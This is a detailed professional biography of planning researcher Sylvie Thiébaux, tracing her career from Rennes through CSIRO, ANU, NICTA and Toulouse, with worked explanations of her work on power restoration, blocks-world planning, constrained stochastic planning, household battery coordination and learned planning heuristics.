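# Sylvie Thiébaux: a professional biography

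## Education and first research posts, to 2001

Sylvie Thiébaux (born 1968) is a French and Australian computer scientist who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with computing courses of action. She is a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and also holds a research post in Toulouse. She describes her interests on her ANU page as planning, scheduling, diagnosis and search, with applications to energy and transport.

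### Automated planning

Three wooden blocks are enough to show what a planner does. Block C sits on block A, and block B is alone on the table. Each arrangement of the blocks is a state. An action moves a block with nothing on top of it to the table or onto another clear block. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. One plan is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. With three blocks, a program can try all 13 arrangements, but ten blocks have 58,941,091, so a planner needs a way to search without visiting most of them.

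If the robot arm drops B three times in ten and A one time in ten, and a dropped block lands on the table, the fixed plan works only 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). A policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state that may arise, does better. In this case the rule is "pick the block up and try again", and it eventually reaches the goal, after about three and a half moves on average. However, the planner must work out responses to accidents that may never happen. If the arm's camera is also faulty, the true state is uncertain, and the planner has to weigh several possible states.

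Time is the other difficulty. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagined a robot that must recognise objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct answer is useless if it comes too late. They proposed anytime algorithms, which a user can stop at any moment and still get an answer, and whose answers improve the longer they run. They also distinguished planning, which is deciding whether and how to act, from scheduling, which is deciding when to carry out actions already chosen.

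### Degrees and thesis

Thiébaux recalls in the ANU Gender Institute's *Passion, hard work, obstinacy, family understanding* that she learned to program in BASIC from a Commodore VIC-20 manual, writing her programs on paper until her school bought the machine. She earned an engineering diploma in 1991 at INSA Rennes, one of France's national institutes of applied sciences. She then did a master's degree in the United States on a scholarship and returned to France for a doctorate at the University of Rennes, which she completed in 1995.

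Sources differ on where Thiébaux took her master's. *HEROIC*, a set of CVs by Thiébaux, Gerchinovitz and colleagues for a Toulouse research project, gives her one entry for 1992, an "MSc (Dipl. Ing.)" from INSA Rennes. ANU's research portal credits the engineering diploma to INSA and the MSc to Florida Tech. In her first-person biography on Underline's speaker page, *Sylvie Thiébaux*, she dates the diploma to 1991 and the Florida master's to 1992. Florida Tech is much better supported, and it fits the American scholarship. Two of her colleagues in *HEROIC* use "MSc (Dipl. Ing.)" for their own French engineering diplomas, so her entry probably describes the INSA diploma and gives the wrong year.

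Her thesis, *Contribution à la planification sous incertitude et en temps contraint*, concerned planning under uncertainty and time limits. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Marie-Odile Cordier as her adviser. In 1996, Thiébaux, Cordier and colleagues presented *Supply Restoration in Power Distribution Systems*, a paper on work with the French electricity utility EDF, at a conference in Portland, Oregon. The paper gives both women's address as IRISA, the computer science laboratory on the Beaulieu campus in Rennes.

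### Plans that can stay unfinished

Before completing her doctorate, Thiébaux wrote a paper with Joachim Hertzberg, William Shoaff and Moti Schneider that addressed both subjects in her thesis title. They presented a first version at the European Workshop on Planning in Vadstena, Sweden, in December 1993. The longer journal version, *A Stochastic Model of Actions and Plans for Anytime Planning under Uncertainty*, appeared in 1995.

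Their planner produces reaction plans, which specify different actions for different outcomes. Each action has several possible effects with known probabilities, and the description of the world may be incomplete or ambiguous. If time runs out before the plan covers every outcome, the planner can start using it, then improve and finish it later.

To decide which gap to fill first, the authors measure the quality of an unfinished plan with the theory of Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. If quality simply means the chance of reaching the goal, the bare three-move plan for the unreliable robot arm scores 0.63. Adding a response to dropping B raises the score to 0.9, since only dropping A can then spoil the plan. Adding a response to dropping A instead raises it only to 0.7, so a planner with time for one addition should deal with B. The score can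 also change during execution. Once B rests safely on C, even the bare plan scores 0.9, and the most useful gap to fill is the one for A.

The group built a planner on this model and named it PASCALE. EDF's network gave it a much harder test than blocks.

### Restoring power after a fault

EDF's distribution network consists of lines, switches that connect them, and circuit breakers that supply them. Each breaker supplies one feeder, a tree of lines that ends at open switches separating it from neighbouring feeders. When a short circuit occurs on a line, the breaker opens to prevent damage, and everyone on the feeder loses power. An operator then has a few minutes to find the faulty stretch, isolate it by opening the remote-controlled switches around it, and restore power to the healthy lines, if necessary from a neighbouring feeder. In the mid-1990s the operators relied on experience and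 on ready-made plans that suited only the network's normal configuration. EDF wanted software that would work faster and cope with larger incidents.

Faults can be hard to locate because the detectors are unreliable. Detectors on the remote-controlled switches are meant to show whether a fault lies downstream, so the fault should lie between the last detector that registered it and the first that did not. But some detectors send nothing, and others send a false reading. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a case with one positive reading out of four where five locations remain possible, even assuming a single fault. The mechanism that moves a switch can also fail and still report success, and the sensor that should show the switch's true position may be dead. If a breaker trips again halfway through the repair, there are at least three possible explanations: a wrong guess about the location,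 a second fault, or a switch that never moved.

The program therefore has to commit to a repair before it knows what is broken. It can read the sensors freely, but the readings are not enough to identify the fault. It can learn more only by operating a switch and comparing the result with what each hypothesis predicts, and different hypotheses call for different repairs.

The team found that none of the existing methods suited the problem. The most general was the partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting when outcomes are uncertain and the true state is hidden. It could express the problem, but its algorithms might have to explore every possible probability distribution over the network's states, and a representative semi-rural network had about 2 × 10^67 states.

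Planners that added probabilities to classical AI methods explored less, but they required an exact goal, and nobody knows in advance which lines can be resupplied. EDF instead wanted to balance supplying as many customers as possible, hospitals first, against limiting switching operations and keeping some spare capacity at each breaker. These planners also required a list of every knock-on effect of every action. Closing one switch may energise several lines or trip a breaker, depending on the positions of other devices, so the lists would grow exponentially with the size of the network. PASCALE avoided this by deducing the effects from general rules about the network, and it handled multiple faults. However, it worked only on toy networks, even with the simplifying assumption that the true state is visible.

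Some automated diagnosis systems combined observation with repair, but for easier problems. One assumed that reliable observations were available on demand and that repairs were reliable. Another covered only replacing components.

So the authors gave up generality and optimal plans and wrote a two-part program for this one task. A diagnostic reasoner keeps a probability for each possible state of the network, and a planner takes the most probable state and plans as if it were certain. After each switching operation, the reasoner updates the probabilities, discards the states that contradict the new readings, and triggers replanning if the most probable state no longer matches the one the plan predicted. The reasoner starts by considering one fault per feeder and considers more only when the readings have ruled out every simpler explanation.

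The planner keeps its search small by considering only plans that extend existing feeders, without shifting load away from any breaker. On the representative network this usually leaves fewer than a hundred plans, which is few enough for it to score them all. The planner may miss a plan that would resupply more lines, but EDF rarely used such plans because they required a complex procedure with the dispatching centre.

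One recorded session illustrates the method. The network has two faults, one beyond switch 11 and one between switches 16 and 18. The detector on switch 16 is wrong, and switch 11 will report that it has opened when it has not. The program has none of this information.

| Likeliest explanation | Repair attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fault, beyond switch 11 | Open switch 11, reclose breaker 1 | Switch 11 stays closed; breaker 1 trips |
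| One fault, between switches 12, 16 and 63 | Open switches 16 and 12, close switch 53 to draw power from feeder 5 | Breaker 5 trips |
| One fault, between switches 16 and 18 | Open switch 18, reclose breakers 5 and 1 | Breaker 5 holds; breaker 1 trips |
| Two faults, in the correct places | Close switch 63 to draw power from feeder 6 | Power holds; the session ends |

The whole session took less than a minute of computing time on a workstation of the period. It ended with the stretch next to breaker 1 still without power, because switch 11 could no longer isolate the first fault. The table also shows that acting on the most likely state led the program to trip breakers three times, and one of those trips cut the supply to a healthy neighbouring feeder. The authors acknowledged that their plans took no account of such risks and meant to add this next. They described their other tests, which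 involved several faults on several feeders, as satisfactory, but reported no comparison with EDF's operators. The work established that the approach was fast enough for a network of realistic size.

### INRIA and CSIRO

Thiébaux dates her appointment at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, to 1995–1997. She probably stayed on the Beaulieu campus, since the 1996 EDF paper gives her address as IRISA, and IRISA's research reports from that year often bear an INRIA number beside the laboratory's own. She continued to work on the power problem for a while, co-writing *Alarm processing and reconfiguration in power distribution system* (1998) with Cordier, Krivine and other colleagues. Electricity networks later became a main subject of her work in Australia.

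She moved there in 1997 for family reasons and joined CSIRO, the national science agency, where she worked in the Mathematical and Information Sciences unit in Canberra until 2001. According to the ANU Gender Institute, whose profile gives no details of the projects, she worked on the use of AI in transport and travel. While at CSIRO, she also finished a study unrelated to transport.

### The blocks world

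Thiébaux and John Slaney, a logician at ANU, had begun to study the blocks world in 1994, while she was still in Rennes. The blocks world is the three-block puzzle described above with any number of blocks. Planning researchers had used it as their standard example since the 1960s, but by the 1990s it had a poor reputation as a toy. *Blocks World* reprints the introduction to a 1997 report in which Slaney and Thiébaux admit that even their friends were worried: "why aren't we obsessed with truck schedules like everybody else?" They answered that complaining about the difficulty of planning problems achieves little, that somebody has to find out why they are hard, and that a clear artificial problem permits both theorems and systematic experiments.

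Finding some plan in the blocks world is easy. A planner can put every misplaced block on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, and any plan must move each misplaced block at least once, so the result is at most twice as long as the shortest plan. Finding the shortest plan is computationally hard, as Gupta and Nau (1992) showed in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. The difficulty comes from deadlocks, in which blocks get in one another's way and one of them must go to the table temporarily before it can reach its final place. A good planner has to choose which blocks to set aside so that as few as possible move twice.

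In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux (1996) studied fast methods for finding nearly shortest plans. They proved that the running time of these methods grows in proportion to the number of blocks, and their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second. This speed let them compare plan lengths on large problems. On average, the methods produced plans of similar length, well below the worst case of twice the shortest length. They conjectured that, as the number of blocks grows without limit, the simplest method might do as well on average as an optimal one. These results set a demanding standard for testing general-purpose planners, since solving large blocks-world problems is not in itself an achievement.

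Fair tests also need unbiased samples. Two blocks have three arrangements: both on the table, A on B, or B on A. A simple program that puts down one block and then tosses a coin to decide whether the second goes on the table or on the first will put both on the table half the time instead of a third of the time. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a generator, BWSTATES, that gives every arrangement the same probability, and a companion program, BWOPT, that finds shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks.

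Slaney and Thiébaux (2001) brought the project together in *Blocks World revisited*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They blamed the low standing of toy problems on careless experiments, and added an analysis of which blocks problems are hard and what structure a planner must exploit to solve them. The paper has 204 citations in Scopus, a citation database. *pddl generators*, a public collection of programs that produce test problems for planners, still uses the generator for its blocks problems.

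## Professor and laboratory director in Canberra

### ANU and NICTA

Thiébaux left CSIRO for ANU in 2001. She told the ANU Gender Institute that the university offered research-intensive positions with full freedom to pursue one's own agenda. From 2003, while at ANU, she also worked for National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research organisation for information and communications technology. ANU and the University of New South Wales were its founding members in 2002, and the federal and state governments funded it.

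*AI @ NICTA* (2012), a survey that Thiébaux wrote with Barnes, Baumgartner and other colleagues, describes NICTA as an independent, not-for-profit company with about 700 staff and PhD students in five laboratories. Its member and partner universities seconded many of its researchers, and most of the others held adjunct university posts so they could teach and supervise doctoral students. ANU contributed Thiébaux's time, so she could work on NICTA projects while keeping her university post.

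Some of her work from these years continued the subject of her thesis. In 2005 she published a method with Little and Aberdeen for planning when several actions run at once and both their outcomes and durations are uncertain. She also worked with Australia's defence science organisation on planning military operations. Two NICTA colleagues were testing diagnosis software on the cascades of alarms at an Australian electricity transmission company, a problem close to the one she had studied for EDF.

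In 2008 she took long service leave and a sabbatical at LAAS-CNRS, a French national research centre laboratory in Toulouse that works on robotics, automation and computing.

Thiébaux's ANU page dates her connection with NICTA to 2003–2016, while her biography on Underline gives 2003–2018. NICTA merged into CSIRO's Data61 in 2016, so the later date probably includes two years with Data61.

### Directing the Canberra laboratory

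Thiébaux directed NICTA's Canberra laboratory from 2009 to 2011, when it had 150 staff and PhD students. The laboratory had recently moved; Computerworld (2007) reported that a new building beside ANU would bring together 165 staff and students from three separate offices and have room for 220.

She counts the directorship among her notable achievements and says that it culminated in a successful bid for funding from the government of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which includes Canberra. She does not give the amount, but the timing suggests that the bid led to a four-year agreement worth A$12 million, which began on 1 July 2012 according to the record of the territory's parliament (ACT Hansard, 2012). The package combined grants with payroll tax waivers (ACT Hansard, 2013).

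This was a modest increase of A$1.8 million over the previous agreement. The territory had already given NICTA A$26.35 million over a decade, according to ACT Hansard. The government argued for continuing partly on financial grounds. According to ACT Hansard, NICTA attracted A$90 million in federal funding to the territory between 2003 and 2011.

### Promotion and the hiring of women

In 2010 Thiébaux became the first woman to reach the rank of professor in ANU's College of Engineering and Computer Science. She called the promotion a great achievement but found it sad that she was the first.

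Thiébaux bases her case for affirmative action on a difference between disciplines. Women leave academia at every stage, so their share falls with seniority. Many women enter the life sciences, and a university can do a lot there by persuading them to stay. Computer science, engineering and physics have few women to begin with, so retention alone cannot close the gap, and departments must also attract women from outside. She and her colleagues persuaded the dean, and the college introduced women-only appointments and a gender equity committee. By her account, this was several years before the university as a whole took the issue very seriously.

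One of the resulting advertisements is in a message signed by Thiébaux, which Williams (2010) forwarded to a mailing list for AI researchers in *Breaking News*. ANU was offering two tenure-track posts in artificial intelligence, with reduced teaching and involvement in NICTA, and reserved one for a woman. Thiébaux was a contact for applicants. She still signed as an associate professor in January 2010, so she was recruiting under this policy before or around the time of her own promotion. She gave no figures for the policy's effect on the college's staff.

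### Plans with a limit on risk

From 2015 to 2018 Thiébaux led a project with Felipe Trevizan at NICTA and Brian Williams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on plans that minimise one quantity while keeping others within set limits. A search-and-rescue drone, for example, should find as many people as possible, quickly, without draining its battery or flying into danger. Setting limits is often easier than combining these aims into a single score, which requires someone to decide how to weigh time against the risk of a crash. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the project, and Thiébaux and colleagues put the budget at €380,000.

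Their model is the constrained stochastic shortest path problem, which has a finite set of states, including a starting state and one or more goals. Each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities and has several costs, such as time, fuel and risk. The task is to find the policy that minimizes the expected primary cost while keeping each of the other expected costs within its upper limit.

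In a small example, two routes lead to the goal. Route A costs 10 and fails with probability 0.20, while route B costs 16 and fails with probability 0.01. The overall risk of failure must not exceed 0.05. Always taking A exceeds this limit, and always taking B stays within it but costs 16 every time and leaves most of the permitted risk unused.

A policy that chooses its route at random can do better. If it takes A with probability p, its risk is 0.20p + 0.01(1 − p), which reaches 0.05 when p is 4/19, or about 0.21. The expected cost is then about 14.74. Taking A more often would break the limit, and taking it less often would raise the expected cost. The best policy must randomise because neither fixed choice has a risk of exactly 0.05. Without the limit, randomising would not help, because an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem always has an optimal policy that makes a fixed choice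 in each state.

The limit applies to the average, however. Over a thousand trips, this policy would take A about 211 times and fail about 50 times in all, but a traveller sent through A still faces a 0.20 risk of failure. In *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2016), Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues explain that they did not limit the worst case because most problems would then have no solution. If a policy can return to a state it has already visited, there is usually some chance that it will loop enough times to exceed any fixed budget.

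#### Counting expected visits

The standard way to find the best random policy is to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. For each state s and action a, the program has a variable x(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. This number can exceed one, because an action may have to be repeated. The robot arm that drops block B three times in ten needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts on average to place it.

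The constraints treat these numbers as a flow. One unit enters at the starting state, everything that enters an intermediate state must leave it, and one unit leaves at the goals. If a state can be a dead end, the program gives it an extra outlet with a penalty. The total expected cost is the sum of each x(s, a) multiplied by the cost of the action, so each limit becomes a single linear constraint.

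Let a and b be the expected number of times the policy takes the first and second routes. The planner minimises 10a + 16b subject to a + b = 1, 0.20a + 0.01b ≤ 0.05, and a, b ≥ 0. The solution is a = 4/19 and b = 15/19. To turn a solution into a policy, the planner divides each x(s, a) by the total for all actions in that state. Here the total is one, so a and b are already the probabilities of taking each route.

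Most planners for the unconstrained problem instead use the expected remaining cost from each state as their variables. This works badly with constraints because the planner would need a separate set of values for every cost, all describing the same random policy. The equations would then multiply unknown probabilities by unknown costs, so the problem would no longer be linear.

#### How i-dual keeps the program small

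Counting visits is difficult because the full linear program needs variables for every state that any sequence of actions could reach, even if the best policy visits only a few hundred of them. Trevizan and colleagues devised i-dual, an algorithm that builds the program piece by piece.

i-dual begins with the starting state and the states one action away. It treats these unexplored states as temporary goals and adds a heuristic estimate of each remaining cost when the policy reaches one. After solving the small linear program for these states, i-dual explores only the temporary goals that receive flow, then solves the enlarged program. It repeats this until all the flow ends at real goals or known dead ends.

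Suppose the example also has a route C, which leads into a region of a million states and has an estimated cost of at least 30. Mixing A and B always has a lower cost, so the small program never sends any flow through C, and i-dual never explores the region. If the heuristics never overestimate, the final policy is optimal. If they do, i-dual may return a policy with a higher cost than the optimal one or miss a solution, but any policy it returns still respects the limits.

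The advantage of i-dual was largest on search-and-rescue problems with a known survivor close by. In one set of these, the full linear program took almost ten minutes on average and i-dual about a tenth of a second. On a five-block problem from a version of the blocks world in which blocks can explode, the full linear program covered about 343,000 states and took 849 seconds on average. With heuristics that guarantee an optimal policy, i-dual explored about 3,500 states and took under ten seconds. The full program solved none of the seven problems with six or more blocks within the 30-minute limit, while i-dual solved six of them.

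I-dual did less well on lifts. In buildings with one or two lifts, the full program beat every version of i-dual that guaranteed an optimal policy. One heuristic took too long to compute, and another gave too little guidance. I-dual could handle three lifts only with a heuristic that sometimes overestimates, so the policy was no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

#### Later work on the same problem

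Trevizan and colleagues described i-dual as the first heuristic search algorithm for these problems, and the project followed it with i²-dual. The two remained the only such algorithms until Schmalz and Trevizan introduced CARL in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025). CARL returns to using remaining costs and avoids the awkward multiplication by penalising risk.

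In the example, the right penalty for a failure that is certain to happen is about 31.6. Both routes then have a combined cost of 16.3, so a planner that considers only the combined cost could choose either. It would always choose A if the penalty were lower and B if it were higher. CARL uses fast planners for ordinary problems to find the penalty at which the choices tie, then works out how to mix those choices. It solved 1,264 of 1,290 test problems, compared with 808 for the earlier methods.

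Schmalz and Trevizan note in another paper that users in aviation and in systems with several agents often want fixed choices instead of random ones. In the example, this would mean always taking B, at a cost of 16 instead of 14.74. Fixed policies are also harder to compute, because finding the best one is NP-complete, while the linear program finds the best random policy in polynomial time.

### The Bruny Island battery trial

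In her other large project of these years, Thiébaux returned to electricity networks. While working at NICTA, she had explained to the ANU Gender Institute that operators of a conventional grid adjust generation to match demand, but they cannot increase the sun or wind when demand rises. They may have to adjust demand instead, for example by storing power in batteries and releasing it at peak times.

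The CONSORT project, which ANU led from April 2016 to September 2019, tested this on Bruny Island, in south-east Tasmania. An undersea cable supplies the island, and demand can exceed the cable's capacity at busy times, such as holiday weekends. The network company, TasNetworks, used to cover the excess with a diesel generator, and the project used household batteries to reduce the need for it. *Consumer Energy Systems Providing Cost-Effective Grid Support (CONSORT)*, from the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA), lists the partners as TasNetworks, the battery-control company Reposit Power and the universities of Sydney and Tasmania. ARENA contributed A$2.9 million of the A$8 million cost, according to a submission published by Energy Networks Australia, the industry association.

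The project planned for up to 40 batteries and ended with 34 households. Together their systems could deliver 127.8 kilowatts and store 333 kilowatt-hours, enough to run at full power for about two and a half hours.

#### Negotiating with batteries

A single computer could control every battery, but it would need detailed information about each household, and its task would grow with every house that joined. Scott and Thiébaux had studied an alternative, the alternating direction method of multipliers, in *Dynamic Optimal Power Flow in Microgrids* (2014). It splits one large optimisation problem into parts that separate computers solve, and uses prices to reconcile their answers. CONSORT's version is called Network-Aware Coordination.

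A 2021 article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine describes the procedure. If the forecast for six in the evening is 50 kilowatts more than the cable can carry, a central server calculates how the network could stay within its limits over the next 24 hours and sends each house a price and a request for power. The controller in each house works out how best to use its battery at that price, perhaps charging at midday to have power in the evening, and replies. If the houses offer only 30 kilowatts, the server revises the prices and repeats the request. The exchange continues until the load is safe for the cable at prices the households accept, with the diesel generator as an alternative source.

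No known theorem guarantees that such a negotiation will end in agreement, because the equations for alternating current are not convex, which means an algorithm can stop at an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The designers therefore had the system use the last successful negotiation if a new one failed. They reported that convergence was not a problem in practice.

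Forecasting caused more trouble, because a battery can help with an evening peak only if it has charged beforehand, and a small island's demand is hard to predict, especially around public holidays. The first full-scale test, at Easter 2018, cut diesel costs by roughly 30% but showed that the forecasts needed to improve. In June, with a new forecasting method, the batteries reacted faster and discharged more strongly.

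#### Results and awards

The system ran for 65 days in 2018, including 16 peaks when demand exceeded the cable's capacity. In *Network-Aware Coordination of Residential Distributed Energy Resources*, Scott, Gordon and colleagues measured a 34% reduction in diesel use over seven peaks with 31 batteries. ARENA put the reduction across all the trial's peaks at about 33%. The batteries could meet only 10% of peak demand, but the diesel generator supplied only the excess, so they could still replace a large share of the diesel.

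Coordination accounted for only part of this saving, because batteries that minimise their owners' bills also reduce the evening peak. ARENA's *CONSORT lessons learnt during trial deployment* attributes half of the saving to the coordination algorithm and half to households optimising their own consumption. The team used simulations to estimate what would have happened without coordination. Scott and colleagues found that coordination made total costs 13% lower than leaving the batteries to act separately. Their simulations also suggested that 100 batteries could cut diesel use by 74%, but the trial did not test that many.

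CONSORT won four energy-industry awards in 2018. ARENA's *The CONSORT Project* (2018) lists three:

- Energy Project of the Year, from the Electrical Energy Society of Australia
- the Business Community Engagement Award, from the Clean Energy Council
- the Tasmanian Engineering Excellence Award, from Engineers Australia

In November, Energy Networks Australia also recognised the project with its Industry Innovation Award. Thiébaux lists all four awards among her honours, but they were for a joint project. Energy Networks Australia's *Innovation and engagement key to energy future* (2018) names TasNetworks as the winner of the innovation award, and Clean Energy Council's *Clean Energy Awards highlight innovative and engaging projects in regional Australia* (2018) names it as the winner of the community award.

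### Action Schema Networks

A planner such as i-dual starts afresh on every problem, so solving a thousand blocks-world problems makes it no better at the next one. Thiébaux's work on neural networks that learn to plan began with an attempt to change this. She, Sam Toyer, Trevizan and Lexing Xie introduced their method in *Action Schema Networks* (2017), presented it at a conference in 2018 and published a longer journal version in 2020.

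An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a network built for five blocks cannot handle fifty. An Action Schema Network is built to fit each problem. It has a small module for each possible action and for each fact that may be true or false, arranged in alternating layers. It connects an action to a fact if the fact is one of the action's conditions or effects. Actions of the same kind, such as putting one block on another, share the same learned numbers, so a larger problem needs more copies of the modules but no further training.

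The team trained the network to imitate a conventional planner's choices on a few small problems. It could then choose actions in much larger problems of the same type without searching. In *ASNets* (2019), Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues tested the approach on seven types of problem and ran an extended evaluation on 18,300 blocks-world problems. They also trained some networks compact enough for a person to read, and used one to work out how its policy carried over to larger problems. The method still needed a separate network for each type of problem and a conventional planner to supply the training examples.

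## The appointment in Toulouse and current research

### A second post

Thiébaux had become a *directrice de recherche*, a senior research grade, at the University of Toulouse by 2023. In a funding application from that year, she and her colleagues list the post among her current positions but give no start date. She had probably begun working with Toulouse by June 2022, when ANITI's *TUPLES* announced a European project led by her. She already knew the local aerospace industry, having led ANU's side of an Airbus project in 2018 and 2019 on planning for aircraft and satellites under uncertainty.

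In Toulouse, Thiébaux holds her academic grade at the university and works at LAAS-CNRS, the laboratory where she spent her 2008 sabbatical. She belongs to its robotics group, RIS (Robotics and InteractionS). ANITI (the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute) funds her research chair. It is one of nine AI clusters in the French national AI plan and has 300 researchers and 19 chairs, according to its 2026 job notice, *Postdoc or PhD in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*.

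Thiébaux kept her chair in Canberra. The 2023 application also lists her as a senior professor at ANU, and ANU's *From Melbourne to Dublin* (2026) still lists her as a professor there.

### TUPLES

Thiébaux coordinated the European project, TUPLES (Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations), which ran from October 2022 to September 2025. Her CV lists €4.4 million in funding, while the University of Bologna, a partner, gives the EU contribution as €3,798,285. The larger figure may include money from outside the EU grant.

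The other academic partners were KU Leuven, Saarland University and the Czech Technical University in Prague. Three companies supplied problems: Airbus, the Italian software firm Optit, and SciSports, a Dutch firm that analyses football data.

In its announcement, ANITI attributed the slow adoption of planning software to a lack of trust. Planners that reason over an explicit model can be slow, and they perform poorly in situations the model leaves out. Systems that learn from data are opaque and offer no guarantee of safety. TUPLES therefore aimed to develop methods that combine the two, to verify and explain the resulting plans, and to demonstrate the methods on industrial problems.

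#### Explaining a plan

Most research on explaining AI concerns single decisions, such as the label a program gives to a photograph. ANITI's *PhD Proposal in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a 2022 call for TUPLES students, describes a series of interacting decisions as substantially harder to explain. In the three-block puzzle, for example, moving C to the table achieves neither part of the goal (A on B, B on C). The move makes sense only because A, underneath C, must later be free to move. An explanation of one step therefore has to cover the steps it makes possible or rules out.

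One of the project's solutions was to explain conflicts between a user's wishes. Suppose a pilot has to divert a flight and wants to land within 40 minutes, burn less than three tonnes of fuel and reach an airport where the airline has staff. If the pilot can satisfy any two of these wishes but not all three, they form a minimal conflict. The pilot then knows that giving up any one of them is enough. The team extended this method to plans with numerical quantities and uncertain outcomes, and built a platform where users can explore such conflicts by talking with a language model.

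#### What the project delivered

The project produced six demonstrators, according to its final summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Airbus had three, for assigning factory workers to tasks, organising the ground logistics of its Beluga cargo aircraft, and choosing a route for a diverted flight. Optit had two, for waste collection and energy management, and SciSports had one, for planning football squads.

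Several results concerned learning. One method learns a problem's rules by questioning an expert, and machine learning cut the number of questions by up to 72%. Thiébaux and her co-authors also developed what they describe as the first decision-focused learning method for planning. Such methods train a predictor on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to. For example, if two routes take 10 and 12 minutes, predictions of 14 and 15 minutes still lead to the faster route, while the more accurate predictions of 11.5 and 11 lead to the slower one.

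The partners developed algorithms that check whether a learned policy can reach a dangerous state. These ran between a hundred and a hundred thousand times faster than earlier ones. A related procedure finds unsafe runs and corrects the actions that caused them. It turned unsafe policies for the Beluga problem into provably safe ones. These proofs apply to a model of the problem, so their reliability in practice depends on how accurate the model is.

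The partners also released a software toolkit, ran a public competition on the Beluga problem and published 68 papers, by the count in AIODP's *The TUPLES project published 68 publications on Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling* (2026). Most of the technologies reached level 4 on the EU's nine-point readiness scale, meaning they work in a laboratory. Some demonstrators reached levels 5 to 7, closer to real use, and SciSports' tool went into an end-user environment. Halfway through the project, Airbus forecast that the hybrid methods would cut manufacturing time by 10%, according to CORDIS's *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations*.

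### The HEROIC chair

Thiébaux now leads HEROIC, an ANITI chair on combining learning, search and optimisation for industrial decisions. The team applied in 2023, and the chair was running by mid-2026, when it advertised a research position for that October. ANITI gives no start date on the chair's page.

The application named Thiébaux, Sébastien Gerchinovitz, Romain Guillaume and Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch of Airbus as principal investigators. The current page lists Thomas Schiex, of the agricultural research institute INRAE, instead of Gerchinovitz and gives no reason for the change.

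The aerospace and automotive companies Airbus, Liebherr and Vitesco are to lend engineers to the chair and provide test problems. The Oncopole, a cancer centre in Toulouse, is to work with the chair on scheduling radiotherapy when patients' other appointments are uncertain.

Part of the research concerns scalability. The team wants neural networks that exploit a problem's structure and so need less data, guarantees about what those networks can represent, better ways of generating training examples, and search methods that use learned advice well.

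The work on robustness concerns schedules that must still work after a disruption. A standard method first computes a schedule for a few scenarios, such as a late delivery or a broken machine. It then searches for another scenario that would ruin the schedule, adds it to the list and starts again. Each round takes a lot of computation, so the team hopes to learn which scenarios to include from the start. The team also studies when and how to rebuild a schedule after an event that none of the scenarios covered.

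ANITI has set numerical goals for the chair:

| Field | Goals |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 50% less manual replanning; 20% lower storage costs; twice the adherence to schedules |
| Space | 5% more high-quality satellite images |
| Health | 80% less need to reallocate machines to patients; 50% less planning work for staff |

These are targets, and ANITI's page reports no results against them yet.

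### Learning heuristics from graphs

Both projects draw on research that Thiébaux and her colleagues have pursued since Action Schema Networks. Those networks learned a policy, and a learned policy may never reach the goal. A learned heuristic is safer because it only guides a search. A bad estimate slows the search, but in a finite problem the search still finds a plan if one exists.

#### STRIPS-HGN and GOOSE

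William Shen, Trevizan and Thiébaux took this approach with STRIPS-HGN, which they introduced in *Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks* (2019). It represents a planning problem as a hypergraph, in which one edge can join all of an action's conditions to all its effects, and trains a neural network on this structure to estimate the remaining cost. Unlike an Action Schema Network, it could apply what it learned to types of problem it had not been trained on, and in some tests it outperformed standard heuristics.

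The hypergraph left out the facts that actions make false. After C moved from A to the table, it would count as being in both places. This simplification makes estimates easier to compute, but it prevents the network from learning the true cost in general. Dillon Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan listed this and other weaknesses of STRIPS-HGN in *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (2023), which describes their planner GOOSE. Another was the size of the hypergraph, which had to include every possible fact and action. A hundred blocks allow 9,900 facts of the form "x is on y", although at most 99 can be true at once. One of GOOSE's graphs includes only the objects, the facts that are currently true and the goals.

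#### From a graph to a number

For the three-block puzzle, leaving aside which blocks are clear, this smaller graph has eight nodes:

- the blocks A, B and C
- the true facts "C is on A", "A is on the table" and "B is on the table"
- the goals "A is on B" and "B is on C"

An edge links each fact or goal to each block in it. The edge's label gives the block's position in the statement, so that "A is on B" differs from "B is on A". Each node's colour shows whether it is a block, an achieved goal, an unachieved goal or some other true fact. The colour also depends on the predicate, such as "on" or "on the table".

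GOOSE first used a graph neural network to turn such a graph into an estimate. In *Return to Tradition* (2024), Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux replaced the network with the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, an older method for comparing graphs. The algorithm gives each node a new colour that depends on its old colour and those of its neighbours. Block A's new colour then stands for "a block that is on the table, must go onto another block, and is under a block that the goal does not require there". After one or more rounds, the program counts how often each colour has occurred, and these counts are the Weisfeiler-Leman features.

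The heuristic multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results. Suppose training gives a weight of one to each unachieved "on" goal, one to A's new colour and zero to everything else. The starting state then scores 2 + 1 = 3, which is the number of moves needed. Moving C to the table uncovers A and lowers the score to 2, and the next two moves lower it to 1 and 0. The same weights apply to larger problems, where the program ignores colours that did not appear in training.

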